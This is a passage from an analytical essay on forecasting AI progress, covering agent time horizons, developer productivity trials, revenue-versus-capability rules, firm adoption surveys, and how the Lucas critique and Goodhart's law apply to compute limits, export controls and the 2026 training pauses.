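| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch AI's estimate. Over seven months that is almost 10 points, which should have made the horizon 3.8 times as long. The gap therefore widened at both success rates, but it nearly tripled at 80% and grew by less than half at 50%.

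Much of the growth in Naam's gap thus comes from the choice of 80%. Between March and October, the odds of success rose 3.6-fold on the longer tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter ones. This flattened the curve, which limits the growth of the 80% horizon even when agents improve at every length. The 80% values in the table also lie far outside the two time bands, so they are much less certain than the 50% values. Naam still has a good reason to look at 80%, because a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs them to be reliable. A flat curve could mean that misunderstandings and broken tools cause failures even on short tasks.

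Naam's estimate of the gap's size is easier to dispute. He acknowledges that METR's task times may be up to ten times too long for an expert. A tenfold correction would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three, which is less than two doublings. He also compares the real-world data mostly with horizons calculated from ECI scores. On the METR chart he uses, Claude Mythos Preview has the highest 80% horizon, at 4 hours, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

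People also choose the tasks on both sides of the comparison. Benchmark designers favour clear problems that a computer can score. Researchers at OpenAI choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they do the ones they expect it to fail themselves, the measured success rate is higher than it would be across all their tasks, and the real gap is larger than Naam's estimate. Differences in instructions could have the opposite effect. METR's agents start with complete instructions, while a researcher may leave something out and explain it later, and OpenAI's measure excludes any success that involved an intervention, even if the only problem was an unclear request.

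A company could separate these effects by saving a random sample of old requests, with the files as they were at the time, and giving them to each new model, so that the mix of tasks stays the same. Until someone publishes such results, the evidence supports a large gap at high reliability and probably some growth in that gap, but not a precise growth rate.

### Developers with and without AI

Even a successful agent can take more of its user's time than it saves, because the user has to write the request, wait for the result and check it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure the net effect on time, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools.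 The developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, yet the developers thought AI had increased their productivity by 20%. Several obvious explanations for the slowdown don't fit the data. Developers used the tools, which appeared in 84% of the screen recordings for tasks where METR allowed AI. They left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions. The slowdown also didn't fade over the trial, as it might have if developers had at first worked unusually hard to outperform AI.

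How people used the tools may have mattered more. Developers who described their AI use as normal lost less time than those who were experimenting or using it as much as possible, but they still didn't save any. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code, relative to the expected size of the task, when they could use AI. This may mean they did the work more thoroughly, but METR considers it weak evidence because line counts vary so much between tasks.

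Unlike METR's testers, the developers in the trial already knew their projects, so they had little to gain from a tool without that knowledge. A forecaster could easily have concluded from METR's benchmark that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would save developers time, because its time horizon was around 50 minutes and it could complete many benchmark tasks nearly as long as those in the trial.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the original developers' task times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out zero effect. But for the original developers, the change from a 19% increase in the first trial to an 18% reduction in the second is a little over twice its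 standard error if we treat the trials as independent, so the effect of AI had probably changed since early 2025.

The size of the change is unclear, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made the time spent on a task hard to measure.

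A trial will understate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it helps with most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. If AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds two of those four, the trial will measure a saving of 12.5%. If they withhold all four, it will measure no saving. METR therefore believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real gain, and calls them very weak evidence of its size.

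This is a serious problem for extrapolation, because as AI gets more useful, developers withhold more of the tasks on which it helps most. The measured gain could level off while the true gain is still rising, and that break in the trend would come from developers' choice of tasks rather than from the models. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or fixed tasks that participants can't choose. It has also considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, but that could deter even more people from taking part.

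Surveys don't require taking anyone's tools away. From February to April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their output. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project.

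The value estimates may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. In the 2025 trial, developers had overestimated the effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Looking back, respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown. The people and the questions were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to fit a trend to what people remember.

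In its November update, OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, agents would have to make the remaining people at least $1/0.6\approx1.7$ times as productive for that trade to be worthwhile. This is in the same range as the results of METR's survey, though the trade was hypothetical.

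### More code than finished software

According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. A forecast of software supply based on the amount of code would therefore have been much too high.

Suppose releases depend on coding activity raised to some power $w$. If both figures apply to the same developers, then

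$$2.8^{\,w}=1.3,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\approx 0.25.$$

On this estimate, doubling the amount of code raises releases by about 19%. Developers also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what users report, and these tasks make up a larger share of the total work once writing code takes little effort. The value of $w$ will probably change when AI can do more of these tasks. Downloads also depend on users, who don't gain time to try new software when more of it is released.

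Inside OpenAI, the average amount of agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that running time measures activity and reveals little about the quality of the results. It also reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, then a day later withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If checking takes as much skilled labour as before, it will limit how much of the extra output anyone can use.

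### Ten times the revenue for 15 points

For revenue, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a simple rule: revenue grows about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If the index rises by $\Delta$ points, revenue should therefore grow by a factor of

$$10^{\Delta/15}.$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, has an ECI score of 154.7, 12 points higher than o1, from December 2024. The rule predicts that a rise of this size multiplies revenue by 6.3. OpenAI's run rate, which is its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, grew about threefold over 2025, and Anthropic's grew about ninefold. Todd estimates 4.7-fold growth for the frontier developers combined. The last column of the table shows how many ECI points per tenfold increase in revenue would have made the prediction correct.

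| Whose revenue | Growth in 2025 | ECI points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the rule | 6.3-fold | 15 |
| OpenAI | About 3-fold | 25 |
| Frontier developers combined | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Anthropic | About 9-fold | 13 |

A forecaster needs to know whose revenue the rule was fitted to, because a fit to one company also includes changes in its market share and can't be applied to the whole industry. An industry-wide fit can be roughly right about total revenue but wrong by a factor of two about OpenAI's. Both models in this test come from OpenAI, so a fairer test for Anthropic would use the rise in its own models' scores.

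The fit also depends on the year. In early 2026, the developers' combined revenue was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. With the ECI rising by 14 points a year, that means revenue grows tenfold for every 15.5 points, which is very close to the rule. But Todd attributes the faster growth to Anthropic's rising share of the total, which doesn't depend on how much revenue a given ECI score brings in. So the rule could match those months well and fail again if Anthropic's growth slows.

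The rule also can't hold for long. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to $67 billion a year. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year, the rule implies about $5 trillion a year after two years and $42 trillion after three, which is more than the annual output of the United States. Revenue growth would have to slow well before then, even if the ECI kept rising at the same rate. Forecasting further ahead requires an estimate of how much customers could spend in total.

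The revenue figures are also uncertain. Those for 2025 are unaudited and come from company statements and press reports. Companies that sell their models through a cloud provider may count the customer's full payment or only their own share. A run rate can also differ greatly from a year's revenue. If revenue grows ninefold over a year at a steady rate, the final run rate is about 2.5 times that year's revenue. Anthropic's recent stock-market listing, which Newsroom America mentions, should improve the data, since listed companies must publish audited annual accounts.

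### Counting the firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025, the question was about using AI to produce goods or services. It now covers any business function, so a firm that uses AI only for its accounts or marketing also counts. The share of firms answering yes went from roughly 10% under the old wording to about 18% under the new one. Most of that jump probably came from the new wording, so a trend line fitted through both parts of the series would overstate the growth in adoption.

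With the new question, the share rose by about a fifth in eight months, from 18% to 22%, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At Todd's eightfold annual rate, the developers' revenue would quadruple in the same time. Revenue also comes from consumers and from other countries, but the difference is so large that spending per customer must have risen a great deal.

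Adoption and revenue are thus poor guides to each other. The Census series counts a firm once whether it pays for one subscription or runs thousands of agents. The series also can't rise above 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, while spending per firm can keep growing for much longer.

### Why the link to revenue is loose

To see where the ECI comes in, we can write a developer's revenue as a product:

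$$\text{revenue}=\text{customers}\times\text{tasks per customer}\times\text{price per task.}$$

A better model can increase the number of customers and tasks, but each factor also changes for other reasons, and the price often falls as models improve. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*. If a developer passes such savings on to customers, its revenue may rise or fall, depending on how strongly use responds to price, which can't be inferred from an ECI score. If a 1% cut in price raises use by $\varepsilon$ percent, halving the price multiplies revenue by $2^{\varepsilon-1}$, so revenue rises by 41% if $\varepsilon$ is 1.5 and falls by 29% if it is 0.5.

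Customers may also pay more without getting more done. Valued at list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use rose from $1,500 a day in September to $2,400 in October. The possible reasons EconoTimes lists include shifts to more expensive models, higher activity and changes in how the models behave. OpenAI's researchers don't pay those prices, but any estimate of useful work based on customers' spending has the same problem, since spending can rise without more work getting done.

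Trust makes the relation between capability and use uneven. Suppose a successful task is worth $g$ to a firm, an undetected failure costs it $l$, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. Letting the agent work unchecked is worthwhile if

$$p\,g>(1-p)\,l,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{l}{g+l}.$$

If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, using an agent unsupervised is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. An improvement from 40% to 70% would then lead to no unsupervised use, while a further rise to 85% could lead to a great deal. Use may therefore jump suddenly even when benchmark scores rise steadily, and the jump may come at a different time for each kind of work.

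Checking the results lowers the success rate an agent needs. If a check costs $c$ and catches every failure before it does harm, delegation is worthwhile when $p\,g>c$. If the check costs a fifth of the task's value, for example, it is worth using an agent that succeeds only 25% of the time. This may be why OpenAI's researchers delegate tasks that agents usually fail. For such tasks, cheaper checking could increase use as much as a better model would.

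Most firms also need time to connect AI to their data and software, decide who is responsible for mistakes and train their staff. OpenAI's researchers have fewer of these problems than most customers, so results from inside the company probably show what other firms could do later rather than what they do now. Even individual users take months to adapt. According to The Tribune, OpenAI reports that daily interactions per account are about 50% higher six months after sign-up than in the first month, and that users try twice as many different tasks. Some of that rise may come from newer models, but if much of it comes from users learning, use would keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving.

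The supply of computing power can raise or lower revenue independently of benchmark scores. A developer without enough chips has to raise prices, limit use or turn customers away, so its revenue follows chip deliveries more closely than the quality of its models. More efficient hardware can ease that limit without any change in the ECI. OpenAI plans to start using its own chip, Jalapeño, by the end of 2026. In OpenAI's tests on three public models, the chip at its peak produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems it was compared with. If electricity limits OpenAI's sales, the chip could allow the company to sell considerably more.

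Competition affects both the industry's total revenue and each company's share of it. A customer choosing between two models cares which is better for the job, so a company can lose sales while its ECI scores are rising. When several models are about equally good, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were on the ECI in November 2026, price and ease of switching matter more. Competition may then lower prices so much that customers get most of the benefit of better models, and developers' revenue grows more slowly than the value of the work their models do.

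## Judging whether a relation would survive a change of policy

The relations between compute, capability and revenue were estimated from years when companies worked under particular laws, prices and safety policies. If a government limits chip sales, or a laboratory decides to stop training after every serious incident, companies will act differently and the fitted numbers may change. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when simulations with their forecasting models implied that a country could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations give no useful information about a new policy, however well the model forecasts under the old one.

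### Firms that expect inflation

Suppose firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected. In Lucas's account, sellers see the price of their own product go up. They can't tell at once whether customers want more of it or whether all prices are rising, so they produce somewhat more. A small version of his model is

$$y_t=\theta\,(\pi_t-\pi^e_t)+u_t,\qquad \pi_t=\mu+\rho\,\pi_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t.$$

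Here $y_t$ is output in percent above its normal level, $\pi_t$ is inflation, $\pi^e_t$ is the inflation that firms expected, and $u_t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ are random. The central bank's policy determines $\mu$ and $\rho$. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the longer a rise in inflation lasts, and average inflation is $\mu/(1-\rho)$. Firms that know the policy expect inflation of $\mu+\rho\,\pi_{t-1}$. Putting that into the first equation gives

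$$y_t=-\theta\mu+\theta\,\pi_t-\theta\rho\,\pi_{t-1}+u_t.$$

An economist can estimate these coefficients by fitting output to this year's and last year's inflation, without considering expectations. The equation will forecast well as long as the policy stays the same. But the coefficient on last year's inflation, $-\theta\rho$, depends on both the firms' behaviour and the bank's policy. If $\theta$ is 0.5 and the bank cuts $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.2, the coefficient changes from −0.4 to −0.1, even though firms respond to a surprise as before.

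| Policy | $\rho$ | Average inflation | Constant | This year's inflation | Last year's inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.8 | 2% | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Higher inflation | 0.8 | 3% | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Less persistent inflation | 0.2 | 2% | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

With permanent inflation of 3%, the old equation gives $-0.2+1.5-1.2=0.1$, a small but lasting gain in output. The true gain is zero, because firms come to expect 3% inflation and the constant falls.

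Under the less persistent policy, the old equation is right on average but wrong in most years. After a year of 4% inflation, firms now expect 2.4%. If inflation turns out to be 2.4%, nobody is surprised and output is normal, but the old equation predicts output 0.6% below normal. A forecaster who checks only the average error will therefore not notice that the relation has changed.

Policy can change $\theta$ as well. In Lucas's model it is

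$$\theta=\kappa\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is how strongly sellers respond to a price rise that they know is specific to their product. The variance of such specific price changes is $\tau^2$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, sellers treat half of any unexpected price rise as specific. If a more erratic policy triples $\sigma^2$, they treat only a quarter of it as specific, and $\theta$ halves. To forecast the effects of the new policy, an economist would therefore need $\kappa$ and $\tau^2$, which the fitted equation doesn't show separately.

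### What the argument requires

The argument applies only if people's expectations enter the relation and respond to policy. If firms always expected 0.8 times last year's inflation out of habit, the coefficient would stay at −0.4 whatever the bank did. The new policy also has to differ enough from the old one to matter, and people have to notice it. A single surprise gives them little reason to revise what they expect for later years.

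How a policy changes also matters. Lucas distinguishes a series of unexplained decisions from a rule that the authorities discuss openly. People learn about unexplained decisions slowly and may at first mistake them for noise, so the coefficients drift unpredictably. With an open rule, forecasters and the people whose behaviour they are forecasting expect the same policy, so forecasters have some hope of calculating the new coefficients. Lucas concluded that policymakers must be open with citizens about policy if they want to forecast how citizens will respond.

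A policy change usually has to be lasting to alter expectations, but a temporary measure can have a large effect if everyone knows that it is temporary. Lucas's example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to last forever buy somewhat more equipment each year. If they expect it to disappear, they bring forward purchases that they would have made later. Suppose a year without the credit has a chance $q$ of being followed by a year with it, and a year with the credit has a chance $p$ of being followed by another. Relative to a permanent credit, switching it on then raises the equipment that firms want by a factor of

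$$\frac{1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta},$$

where $r$ is the cost of capital and $\delta$ the share of equipment that wears out each year. Lucas used 14% and 15%. If the credit comes often but never lasts more than a year, the factor is about 7. If it is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor is about 4.5. These numbers assume that firms adjust within a year, and Lucas thought a more realistic delay would make the second one somewhat smaller. Even so, an economist who treated the credit as permanent would be wrong by several times, not by a few percent.

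Lucas accepted that the same models were good at short-term forecasting. Forecasters kept them accurate by refitting equations and adjusting constants whenever recent errors were all in one direction. This works if the coefficients drift slowly, but over many years the drift adds up, so the good short-term record is no evidence about the distant effects of a policy. A forecaster who refits the ECI trend each time a new model comes out is in much the same position. The next forecast may be excellent, but that is no reason to trust the trend in a world with a limit on training compute.

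He also noted that not all drift comes from expectations. Technological change can shift the relation between a firm's inputs and its output even when no policy changes. In AI, better training recipes change the capability that a given amount of compute produces, so a break in that relation is not a sign that the Lucas critique applies.

Some historians of economics think the critique did harm because its supporters concluded too much from it. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that supporters turned valid results about particular models into a general claim that one can't estimate the effects of policy when policy reacts to the economy. In their account, this held back practical work on stabilising the economy until the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates from inflation and output, succeeded in the 1990s. Lucas also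 proposed estimating how the coefficients vary with the policy rule, then using the coefficients for the new rule. That requires data from more than one rule, or a good theory of how people respond.

### The testable opposite

Engle, Hendry and Richard gave a name to the case in which a relation does survive. In *Exogeneity* (1983) they called it super exogeneity. Take an outcome $y$ and an input $x$. We can always split their joint probability distribution into two parts:

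$$f(y,x)=f(y\mid x;\,\phi_1)\;f(x;\,\phi_2).$$

The coefficients that a forecaster uses to predict $y$ from the input $x$ are in $\phi_1$, and the parameters that describe the input's behaviour, which a policy may change, are in $\phi_2$. The input is weakly exogenous if a forecaster can ignore $\phi_2$ when estimating the coefficients without losing any information. Super exogeneity also requires $\phi_1$ to stay the same when $\phi_2$ changes. The inflation equation fails this requirement because its coefficients depend on $\mu$ and $\rho$, which describe the input.

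*Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) also discusses strong exogeneity, which requires both weak exogeneity and that past outcomes don't affect the input. It is needed for forecasting several periods ahead from a path of the input fixed beforehand. Training compute probably lacks it, because revenue from today's models helps pay for the next chips. So even if a relation from compute to capability survives a change of policy, a ten-year forecast that takes the path of compute as given could still go wrong.

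To test for super exogeneity, a forecaster fits an equation for the input, looks for dates at which that equation broke, and adds indicators for those dates to the equation for the outcome. If the input's behaviour clearly changed but the indicators add nothing, the relation survived those changes. If the input's behaviour never changed much, the test is uninformative, because a relation can pass it when nobody has yet tried a different policy. Changes in the input's average are the most useful for this test. In the table above, higher average inflation makes the old equation wrong in the same direction every year, whereas the errors from lower persistence cancel out.

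### Does the critique matter in practice?

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether relations survive a change of policy. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also used tests of super exogeneity to show that a relation for the demand for money in Britain contradicts the critique, and reported that numerous other studies had similar results. But a relation can also pass such a test because the test is too weak to detect a change.

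Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, examined this with an artificial economy in which people look ahead and know the central bank's rule, so that the critique is true by construction. He generated 120 quarters of data under one rule and 120 under another, basing the rules on estimates of how the US Federal Reserve behaved before and after about 1980. In one pair of estimates, the bank's interest rate rose by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the early period and by 1.53 in the later one. He raised some of these responses by about 30%, because the early rule would otherwise have made his model unstable. He then fitted equations that left out expectations and applied Chow's test at the true date of the change, repeating this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules.

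If the coefficients had not changed, the test would have reported a break in about 5% of the samples. In the economies with forward-looking people, the median rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. More than doubling the sensitivity of spending to interest rates raised the highest rate to 45%. An economist with sixty years of quarterly data would therefore usually have concluded that the equations were stable.

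Rudebusch thinks the test found no break mainly because the coefficients hardly changed, not because the test was weak. Equations estimated under different policy rules implied similar economic responses to a shock. He also found that making people in the model look further ahead didn't always make breaks easier to detect, because in his most forward-looking model the economy returned to normal quickly under every rule. But he cautions that stability under past changes doesn't make a model suitable for studying rules outside historical experience.

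Jesper Lindé had reported the opposite in 2001, finding significant shifts in equations fitted to artificial data. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's artificial economy reproduced real business cycles badly and that his policy rules were about the quantity of money, which is hard to interpret for much of the period. Together, the studies show how much the answer depends on the choice of artificial economy.

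A later reply, *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006), points out that Chow's test assumes equally large random errors before and after the change. In the paper's model, the new policy changed the size of the errors as well as the coefficients, which made the test much worse at finding breaks. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for this, they found instability in both artificial data and US data from around the early 1980s. The scatter of AI scores around their trend can also change, for instance when developers start tuning models to particular benchmarks, so a forecaster who tests for a break after a new policy should allow for different scatter on each side.

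A model that includes expectations explicitly may still be unstable when policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer tested this in a working paper that preceded their 2003 article, and found that some forward-looking models may be less stable across policy regimes than backward-looking ones that fit the data better. Equations for people's decisions can be wrong even when a theory justifies them. The same caution applies to the compute model by Whitfill and colleagues. Its constants come from one company over eight years of steady growth, and a change of policy could show that its equations were wrong.

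### Modest interventions

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha proposed a compromise in 2003. A model fitted to the past can be used to estimate the effects of a "modest" intervention, meaning one too small to change people's beliefs about the policy rule. An interest rate slightly higher than usual for two quarters would probably qualify, because people see deviations of that size anyway.

Wang (2026), in *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models*, studies interventions that surprise people in each period and considers them most credible over short windows. The assumption that people still believe the old rule is in place is least plausible when the surprises are "large, persistent, and one sided", since people would then suspect that the rule itself had changed.

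Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show that the best policy can depend on whether people know about it in advance. They calculated the best path for US interest rates from the beginning of 2006, first for a central bank that surprises people every quarter and then for one that announces its path. With surprises, the best rates were much higher than the actual ones, but the surprises had to be large for several quarters in a row, so it is hard to believe that people would keep being surprised. With the usual method, which treats estimated coefficients as if they were exact, the announced path differed from the surprise path in shape and even in sign.

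A forecaster can check whether an intervention is modest by comparing it with past variation. If frontier compute has grown three- to sixfold in each recent year, fourfold growth next year is within that range. A rule that stops growth for three years would be outside it, and forecasters can't tell from past data how developers would respond.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which is often confused with the Lucas critique, comes from Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In 1975 he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Central banks had noticed that the quantity of money moved with prices. When they tried to control prices by controlling one measure of money, banks and customers switched to other forms, and the measure became a poor guide to prices.

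The Lucas critique applies when people respond to a rule because it changes what they expect. Goodhart's law can apply even when expectations play no part, as long as somebody gains from changing a measure and can do so without changing the underlying quantity. Suppose a model gains 10 points on a benchmark in a year, 9 from greater ability and 1 from familiarity with the test. If the benchmark then becomes a selling point, the next year's 10 points might include 6 from ability and 4 from familiarity. The benchmark trend would still be straight, but someone who used it to forecast success on real work would expect 9 points' worth of improvement instead of 6, which is 50% too much.

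A law that imposes duties based on a model's benchmark score can cause both problems. Once developers expect the law, they have a reason to keep scores low. This changes their training before the law takes effect and makes the score a worse measure of ability.

### Loss has no expectations

Lucas and the economists who tested his argument wrote about consumers, firms and central banks, so applying their work to AI is an inference. Some of the relations between training compute, data, benchmark scores and deployment are more likely to survive a change of policy than others.

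Within a single training recipe, the critique barely applies to the relation between compute and loss, because the loss doesn't depend on expectations about next year's chip policy. An export ban doesn't change how far the loss falls when a developer doubles the parameters and the text. If a law prevents a developer from using some of its text, the formula needs a smaller value for $D$, and the constants may change because the mix of text is different. A different mix is a change in the recipe, and the developer can measure its effect with new pilot runs.

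The relation between compute and loss at the frontier is less safe, because it also contains a decision. Developers choose how to divide compute between parameters and text, and in 2022 they changed their rule for doing so. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, we can compare the two rules. Start with a model of 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, then increase compute a thousandfold:

| Rule for dividing compute | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
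|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 155 billion | 129 billion | 2.06 |
| Hoffmann | 32 billion | 632 billion | 2.03 |

Hoffmann's rule would have reached Kaplan's loss with less than half the compute. Both rows use the same formula in $N$ and $D$, so the formula could have survived the change of rule that broke the curve of loss against total compute. As in the cases Lucas described, a fitted coefficient implicitly included a decision rule, although here the rule didn't depend on expectations about government policy.

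When developers' choices affect a relation, forecasters should therefore keep the quantities developers choose as separate inputs wherever the data allow. For example, a tax on compute might lead developers to use smaller models and more carefully selected text. A formula with separate terms for model size and text can represent at least part of that response, unlike a single curve against compute.

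### Scores, thresholds and the wording of a rule

Benchmark scores are the link most exposed to Goodhart's law, because laboratories advertise them and customers compare them. Training on the test task has already shifted the relation between compute and scores, without any change in regulation. A rule that refers to scores would give developers another reason to influence them. Developers would try to raise scores if a government bought only models above a certain score, and to lower them if it required inspections above that score.

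Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a rule of this kind, because it depends on a measured pace of progress. A company that faces new duties above a threshold has a reason to prefer whichever reasonable analysis gives the lower estimate. Anthropic still declared that it had met its threshold, so the incentive alone doesn't prove that the estimate was affected. A forecaster can guard against this incentive by tracking a measure that the rule doesn't mention, such as success on tasks that an outside group keeps private.

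Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would probably raise the benchmark scores that models reach at a given loss. How much is hard to predict, because no laboratory has had to keep loss fixed while it still had plenty of money and researchers. OpenAI's gains from post-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are a useful precedent, but OpenAI made them without such a limit.

The wording of a compute limit determines which part of the trend survives. A rule that freezes only the size of the largest training runs leaves the gains from better recipes, which could grow for a while if developers used the spare chips for experiments. Freezing all of a developer's compute would gradually end those gains too, if Whitfill and colleagues are right about experiments.

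Rules based on compute also change which compute developers count and how they build models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer slightly above that level might be able to shrink its training run and recover some of the lost capability by letting the model use more compute when it answers. Near the threshold, the rule would then raise the capability reached with a given amount of training compute. Developers far above the threshold cannot avoid the extra duties, so the rule gives them no such reason to reduce training compute.

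### Spending and adoption are bets on future rules

The critique applies most directly to compute growth and adoption. A company that builds a data centre has to predict the demand for AI over several years, electricity prices, and which chips and models it will be able to use. If any of these expectations changes, the company's spending this year can change too, even if current models and laws stay the same.

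A simple calculation shows how strong this can be. Suppose a firm can adapt its work to AI and would then save an amount $v$ each year. It discounts future savings at a rate $r$, and each year there is a chance $q$ that a new law will end this use of AI for good. In continuous time, the investment is worth

$$\frac{v}{r+q}.$$

With $r=10\%$, the firm should be willing to spend up to ten times the yearly saving if there is no risk of a ban, but at most five times if $q=10\%$. This drop can happen before any ban is passed, and the AI system is equally good in both cases. A relation between capability and adoption estimated from years with little risk of a ban would therefore overestimate adoption once firms began to expect one. In the tax example, Lucas found the same kind of effect in years when the credit was off, because firms knew it might come back.

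Expectations can also increase current spending. If a firm expects new limits on chip purchases next year, it may buy early, and the resulting jump in compute will look like faster growth. A forecaster who extends that growth will overestimate later purchases, which will fall both because of the limit and because firms have already bought what they need.

Consumers' decisions are probably less sensitive to rules that are far in the future. Someone with a monthly subscription can cancel it when the law changes, so they gain little by predicting the law. The critique should therefore matter more for data centres and large business projects than for the number of people who use a chatbot. This is a guess based on how long the commitments last, and adoption data broken down by contract length would be a good test of it.

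### Export controls on chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. These changes were large, lasting and public, so the Lucas critique applies to them better than to most AI policies.

Chip purchases seem to have responded to expectations of new export controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia's chips amid fears of further controls. New controls came two months later. Anyone who treated those orders as ordinary demand would have overestimated how much the companies would buy in a typical year, just as an economist would overestimate demand for equipment by relying on purchases made just before a tax credit expired.

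The controls also affected training recipes. The 2022 rules covered chips that could both compute and exchange data above certain speeds, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers a chip called the H800, which exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of these chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company organised the training so that chips spent less time waiting for data from each other. In terms of Ho's equation, a rule meant to limit compute $F$ may have helped to raise the recipe quality $b$. If so, a forecast that reduced compute but kept recipe quality the same would have been too pessimistic about DeepSeek.

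It is hard to say how much of that improvement the controls caused, because saving computing time is also profitable for developers with unrestricted chips. A better test would compare Chinese and American developers before and after the controls. The forecaster would first check that compute growth in China slowed relative to the United States. If it did, the forecaster would then check whether capability at a given amount of compute improved faster in China. If it improved at the same rate in both countries, the relation probably survived the policy.

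Even that comparison has serious problems, because developers often don't publish their training compute and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. Recipes also spread, so a method that a Chinese laboratory develops because of the controls may soon raise the scores of American models. The gap between the countries would then stay the same even though the policy had changed the recipe in both.

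### The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In September, after further incidents with its agents, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses look like natural experiments, though the first was too small to have much visible effect on a capability trend.

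If the two-week pause had stopped all progress at the frontier, the ECI, which rises 14 points a year, would have ended up about half a point lower. Nobody could have seen that difference, because scores scatter around the trend by roughly 3 points. A complete stop would have to last about 11 weeks to lower the index by that much. But other work at OpenAI continued during the August pause, and so did training at other companies. The ECI record was above its trend later in the autumn, which is compatible with the pauses having had little or no effect.

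The two announcements also led people to expect different things. A two-week pause that is over by the time the public hears about it is close to a modest intervention, so the old trend should remain usable. A promise to stop until safeguards are good enough is a rule, but a vague one, because outsiders don't know what evidence would satisfy OpenAI. By Lucas's reasoning, developers' responses to such a rule would become predictable only once they understood it.

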